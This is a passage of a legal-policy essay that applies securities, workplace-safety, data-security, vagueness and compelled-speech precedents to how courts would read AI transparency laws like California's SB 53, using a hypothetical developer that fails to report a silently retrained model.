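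Suppose Basic's shares had been trading at $20 when the talks began. A merger at $46 would be worth another $26 a share. If the merger had a 10% chance of going ahead, the talks would be worth 0.1 × $26, or $2.60 a share, which is 13% of the price. Most investors would want to know that. With a 1% chance, the talks would be worth 26 cents a share, or 1.3% of the price, and their importance would be debatable. The Court set no threshold between those figures, but it listed evidence that judges should consider, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers, the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

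Companies later sought a bright-line rule based on statistical significance. Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which brought in 70% of its product revenues, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Doctors and researchers had told the company that some patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx did not tell investors about these reports and, when the press reported the story, called the suggestion of a link unfounded. Its shares later fell by almost a quarter in a day. Matrixx argued that it had no duty to disclose the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant.

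In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that no bright-line rule can settle when reports of side effects are material to investors. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. Judges have to consider the source, content and context of the reports. But the decision doesn't oblige companies to disclose every complaint, and statistical significance still counts as one consideration, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* pointed out. The Court decided only that the investors' claim could go ahead, not that they had proved it.

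An AI developer could easily end up in Matrixx's position. Suppose a retrained model's score on a 200-question security test rises from 50% to 58%. With a standard error of five points, the developer can fairly say that the gain might be due to chance. But if three experienced testers have separately told the developer that the new version finds attacks the old one could not, a judge who followed *Matrixx* would not decide the matter on the statistics alone.

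Materiality transfers most easily to SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements, which uses almost the same words as securities law. It helps less with "substantially modified", for two reasons. Securities judges ask what a reasonable investor would want to know, but SB 53 doesn't identify its reader, and a customer choosing a chatbot would consider different changes important than an official planning for cyberattacks would. Securities judges can also check their conclusion against the share price, which moves when the news comes out, but catastrophic risk has no market price.

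### Reasonable practicability and the burden of proof

British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The classic interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board had not shored up that stretch and argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much.

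The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before any accident. The Board therefore could not rely on the cost of shoring up every road, because it had to show that it had considered the danger on this particular road.

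The gross disproportion test can require a company to spend more on a precaution than the precaution is expected to save. Suppose a full risk assessment of an AI update would cost $150,000 and would prevent an expected $100,000 of harm. The assessment would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but under the *Edwards* test the developer would probably still have to do it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The courts have never fixed a ratio, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive has worked with factors of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, so the higher the risk, the more a company has to spend.

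The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made breaching this duty a crime. Under section 40, the defendant has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors need to prove only that the employer exposed people to a risk, and don't have to identify the precaution it should have taken. The Court of Appeal had held in 2002 that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer knows far better than the prosecutor what it could have done.

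The European Commission, by contrast, thought "so far as is reasonably practicable" was too lenient. It took Britain to the EU Court of Justice, arguing that the phrase let employers escape a duty that European law made almost absolute. The Court dismissed the case in 2007, holding that the relevant directive did not make employers liable without fault and that the Commission had failed to show how the British wording fell short. Neither side's main complaint was that employers couldn't understand the phrase.

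Section 40 would be more useful to an AI regulator than the gross disproportion test. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the Attorney General would have to prove that the silent retraining made the model "substantially modified". If the experts on each side were equally convincing, the developer would win. A legislature could shift the burden of proof to large developers. Once the state had proved that a company changed a model's weights, permissions or safeguards without publishing a report, the company would have to prove that the change did not materially raise catastrophic risk. Evenly balanced evidence would then lead to a penalty, and a developer with no record of its reasons would have great difficulty proving its case.

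The danger is that developers would report everything as a precaution. It might also be unfair to ask a company to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since many such abilities have no reliable test. A developer should therefore have to show that its conclusion was reasonable given the evidence it had or should have gathered.

### Reasonable data security

Hackers broke into the systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a law that prohibits "unfair" business practices but does not mention computers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never adopted rules on data security, so the company could not have known what the law required.

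The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). By then, Congress had added a test under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The court read this test as a cost-benefit calculation that includes the probability and expected size of the harm, much like that in *Basic*. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct fails the test.

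Wyndham had a weak case. According to the FTC, it had no firewalls at critical points in its network and stored card details in readable text. The judges thought the company should have realised, after the second attack at the latest, that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guide for businesses in 2007, as well as its complaints against other companies with poor security. The guide and complaints weren't binding, but they helped show what a careful company would have known.

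The appeal concerned only whether the case could proceed, and Wyndham later settled without a fine. The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation of this law, while California can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of SB 53. A court might therefore expect SB 53 to give somewhat clearer notice. The phrase "substantially modified" also has no cost-benefit test.

### Vagueness and fair notice

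The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the government from punishing people under a law so vague that they have to guess what it means. Vague laws also let officials punish whomever they dislike. A company can ask a court to strike down the whole law, or argue only that it lacked fair notice that the law covered its own conduct.

Getting a whole law struck down for vagueness is difficult. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village ordinance that required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Unless a law threatens constitutional rights, a challenger has to show that it is vague in *all* its applications. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because it plainly covered at least some of the shop's stock, which was displayed next to drug magazines.

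The Court also explained why some laws can be vaguer than others. Businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act, and can often ask the authorities what it means. A mistake has less severe consequences when the penalty is civil rather than criminal. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness. But courts apply a stricter test if the law might interfere with free speech.

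Most of this favours SB 53. It imposes civil penalties on a few companies with large legal departments, and the maximum for a single violation is tiny compared with their revenue. Two points favour developers. No agency is responsible for explaining the change triggers to them, and the Act compels them to publish statements, so it regulates speech.

Justice Neil Gorsuch has questioned courts' leniency toward vague civil laws. In a 2018 opinion that no other justice joined on this point, he noted that many civil penalties are harsher than criminal ones. His objection is weak when the penalty is a $1 million fine, but it would be stronger against an order to shut down a model, which the ASSURE Act would allow. But even criminal laws can use open-ended terms. British employers can be convicted for failing to do what was "reasonably practicable", and American executives can go to prison for deliberately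 deceiving investors about a "material" fact.

The more modest argument, about fair notice, has succeeded more often. General Electric drained toxic chemicals called PCBs from old transformers, flushed the transformers with a solvent, and distilled the solvent to reuse some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the company $25,000 because it read its rules as requiring the company to incinerate the contaminated solvent without distilling it first. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the EPA's reading but cancelled the fine, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's public statements. Different EPA offices had even disagreed about it.

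An official can therefore be right about what a law means and still be unable to punish the first company that read it differently. That outcome still has some value because every other company then knows the official reading.

### A vague duty and a vague remedy

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, lost a case before the FTC over its data security. The FTC ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*. In June 2018, a federal appeals court cancelled the order.

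The judges objected to the remedy and did not decide that the underlying duty was too vague. Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) records that they assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice. The order required the company to replace its whole programme with one that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Orrick, 2018), but did not require it to stop any particular practice.

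In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying its order, for which a company can be held in contempt. The FTC's expert would say that a reasonable programme needed a certain safeguard, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would give the judge no way to choose between them. Midpage's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) lists earlier cases in which courts required clear and convincing evidence of contempt and held that penalties for violating vague commands breach due process.

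Courts have good reason to be stricter about remedies than about duties. A legislature has to write duties for companies and technologies it has never seen. A judge issuing an order has one company in court and knows what it did wrong, so the judge has much less excuse for being vague. Most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements had similar wording, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), and the FTC responded by writing more detailed ones.

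If California won a case over the silent retraining, an order to "report all substantially modified models" would therefore be a poor remedy. It would repeat the statute and start the same argument again at the next update. A better order would tell the developer to:

- publish a report on the July version within 14 days;
- run the same security tests on each new version and on the last version it reported;
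- send the state the results and a signed explanation before each release, for three years.

The first item ends the violation, and an official can check the other two without defining "substantially". *LabMD* does not bind California state courts, but they also expect orders to be clear enough to obey. The same problem of unclear orders could arise in California's suit against OpenAI, where the state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices.

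### The challenge to California's training-data law

Courts came closest to ruling on an AI safety reporting duty in March 2026, in *X.AI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to block the law while its lawsuit continued, arguing that the law was too vague and violated its freedom of speech.

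Judge Jesus Bernal was not persuaded by xAI's argument that California's AI training disclosure law was too vague. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasons. He accepted that "high-level summary" was not "the picture of clarity standing alone", but the law followed the phrase with a list of twelve topics. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. When xAI objected that the list of topics was not exhaustive, the judge replied that under earlier rulings a law can be clear enough with no list of factors at all.

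He also criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). For example, xAI had asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers, but had not shown that it had any such systems. A developer facing a penalty over a real update could argue from the facts of that update.

The ruling helps defend SB 53's requirements for the contents of a transparency report, because the Act also lists those contents. It helps less with the term "substantially modified", which the Act does not follow with a list. The judge was deciding only whether xAI was *likely* to win, and said later evidence might change the result.

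**Compelled speech.** The free-speech argument is a bigger threat to AI reporting laws than vagueness. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, described three tests that a court might apply when a law forces a company to publish something:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
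- **The *Zauderer* test** covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most laws pass.

Judge Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test. He thought that buyers could use the summaries to compare models, but also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

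Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while a ruling on vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013. Lawyers supporting California expected the state to win. Groups including the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) pointed out in a brief supporting the state that xAI had already complied with AB 2013 without apparent harm to its business.

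SB 53 is in one respect more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013, because summarising catastrophic risk involves judgement, unlike stating a model's release date or languages. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online companies report on risks to children, because it required them to "opine on" harmful content. Those reports were confidential, so sending a report to an official instead of publishing it may not avoid the objection.

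California could reasonably answer that SB 53 requires a developer to summarise assessments it has already made under a framework it wrote itself, and doesn't tell it what to conclude. In another case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require social media companies to disclose the moderation policies they already have. Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements where they can. A duty to publish test scores for the old and new versions would therefore be easier to defend and enforce than a duty to publish an opinion about danger.

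### The silent retraining in court

Suppose the Attorney General sues over the file described earlier, seeking a $1 million penalty. The developer's model scored 40% on simulated network attacks in its last reported version and 60% in July. An outside tester had warned the developer's engineers that anyone could get around the safeguards within an hour. The developer had recently published a new report on another model after a 12-point gain in biology. Its framework specifies only that the safety team decides case by case.

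The state would do best to avoid a general definition. It could argue that "substantially modified" covers this update, whatever the phrase means in borderline cases. Large developers must use the report to summarise catastrophic-risk assessments, so a change is substantial if it would make the last summary seriously misleading to a reader who cared about that risk. After the update, the model could complete 50% more attacks, and its safeguards no longer worked. The developer is an expert business facing a civil penalty, and it had treated a smaller gain as reportable two months earlier. The legislature provided a good-faith defence for misleading statements but not for failing to publish, which suggests the omission was deliberate.

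The state could also borrow the definition of "substantial modification" that applies under AB 2013. California's *Civil Code section 3110* defines this as an update to an AI system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. A 20-point gain easily meets that definition.

The developer could also use the same definition in its own defense. The legislature defined "substantial modification" in 2024, and a year later it passed SB 53 with a similar phrase and no definition. If it had wanted the same meaning, it could have copied the words or referred to them. Instead, it told large developers to describe how *they* determine when a model is substantially modified enough to need a report. The developer would say that it did this, gave the decision to a qualified reviewer, and published nothing because the reviewer called the change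 minor. It had no official guidance and no agency that could give it a binding answer. It would argue that if the state now has a better test, the state should announce the test and apply it to the next update, as the court in *General Electric* in effect required the EPA to do.

The developer could also argue that it published the earlier biology report voluntarily. The California Legislature said that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more than the minimum. The developer could add that courts would discourage openness if they treated every voluntary report as an admission.

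On these facts, the state should probably win. The developer's reading leaves the decision to the developer, but that doesn't explain why its reviewer compared the July model with the wrong version and never saw the tester's email. Fair notice protects a company that could not tell what the law required, and it helps much less when the company never showed the important evidence to the person who had to decide.

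Small changes to the facts could reverse the result.

| Fact | Helps the state if | Helps the developer if |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's published criteria | The update met one of them | The criteria were sensible and the update clearly fell short |
| Official guidance before the release | It called a similar change substantial | It called a similar change minor, or did not exist |
| Earlier warnings | The state had objected to a similar omission by the same company | This was the first dispute of its kind |
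| Evidence at the time | Staff knew about a large gain or a failed safeguard | Careful tests found little change |
| Similar updates | The company had reported smaller changes | It had treated them all the same way |
| Other developers | Most reported comparable updates | None did |
| Screening record | It was missing, or left out bad results | It was complete, and somebody wrote it before the release |

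The first two rows matter most. If the framework had promised a report after any ten-point gain, the developer could hardly claim it lacked notice of its own threshold. If the framework had set the threshold at 25 points and explained why, the state would first have to persuade the court that the developer's criteria were not final, and then that the developer should have known they were inadequate. The developer should win even with its vague framework if the gain was eight points and there was no email and no earlier biology report.

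This gives developers another reason to publish clear criteria, which partly offsets the legal risk of making precise promises. A company with a sensible threshold has a strong defence for every update below it. Deciding case by case allows more freedom, but leaves the company with little to show a judge if someone challenges a decision.

The state can also improve its position with little effort. After a doubtful update, it could write to the developer explaining why it thinks a report was due, and take no further action. California's ban on informal rulemaking should not prevent this, because a letter about one company's update is not a general rule. If the same company later did not report a similar update, it would be in much the same position as Wyndham after the second attack.

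### Who has the last word

For 40 years, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently and explained it well. Earlier, in *Basic*, the Supreme Court gave "due deference" to views in a brief from the SEC, the securities regulator.

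*Loper Bright* would matter if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one. Suppose a federal act required reports on "substantially modified" models and an agency interpreted this as a ten-point gain. A court could reject that interpretation and choose another. But the Supreme Court recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, in which case judges check only whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. A single clause authorising the agency to define "substantially modified" would make a court much less likely to overturn its definition.

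The decision does not govern how state courts read state laws. California's judges also interpret statutes independently, but under *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) they give an agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify. They give much more weight to a formal rule that the legislature empowered the agency to make. New York's courts tend to defer to an agency on questions that call for its expertise, but not on questions purely about what a statute's words mean. If the New York office adopted a technical definition under its rulemaking power, a court would probably respect it.

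Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. California's Supreme Court could decide that "substantially modified" refers to changes in risk, while New York's Court of Appeals decides that the same words refer to any large change in performance. The US Supreme Court could not settle that disagreement, because it could only decide whether either law, as the state courts read it, violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Developers would probably follow the stricter reading everywhere, since they usually release the same model in every state.

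A company can challenge a European Commission fine in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The AI Act lets these courts cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The company would rely on the principle of legal certainty, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to know their obligations, especially when they face a penalty.

The EU courts don't read this principle as requiring precise definitions. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and kept records for two cartels of chemical companies. It argued that it could not have foreseen a fine, because EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies and says nothing about consultants who help them. The Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2015. It held that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, particularly if the company is a professional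 one that should take special care in assessing its risks. The courts would probably reject the same argument from an AI developer fined for a missing update.

The Commission's own documents would limit what it could do, because the EU courts have held that it can't depart from its published guidelines in a particular case without giving good reasons. A company that followed the Code of Practice closely would therefore have a strong defence if the Commission later demanded more. A company that refused to sign would have to argue from the broad words of Article 55, and could expect the judges to ask why it didn't take advice on what those words meant.
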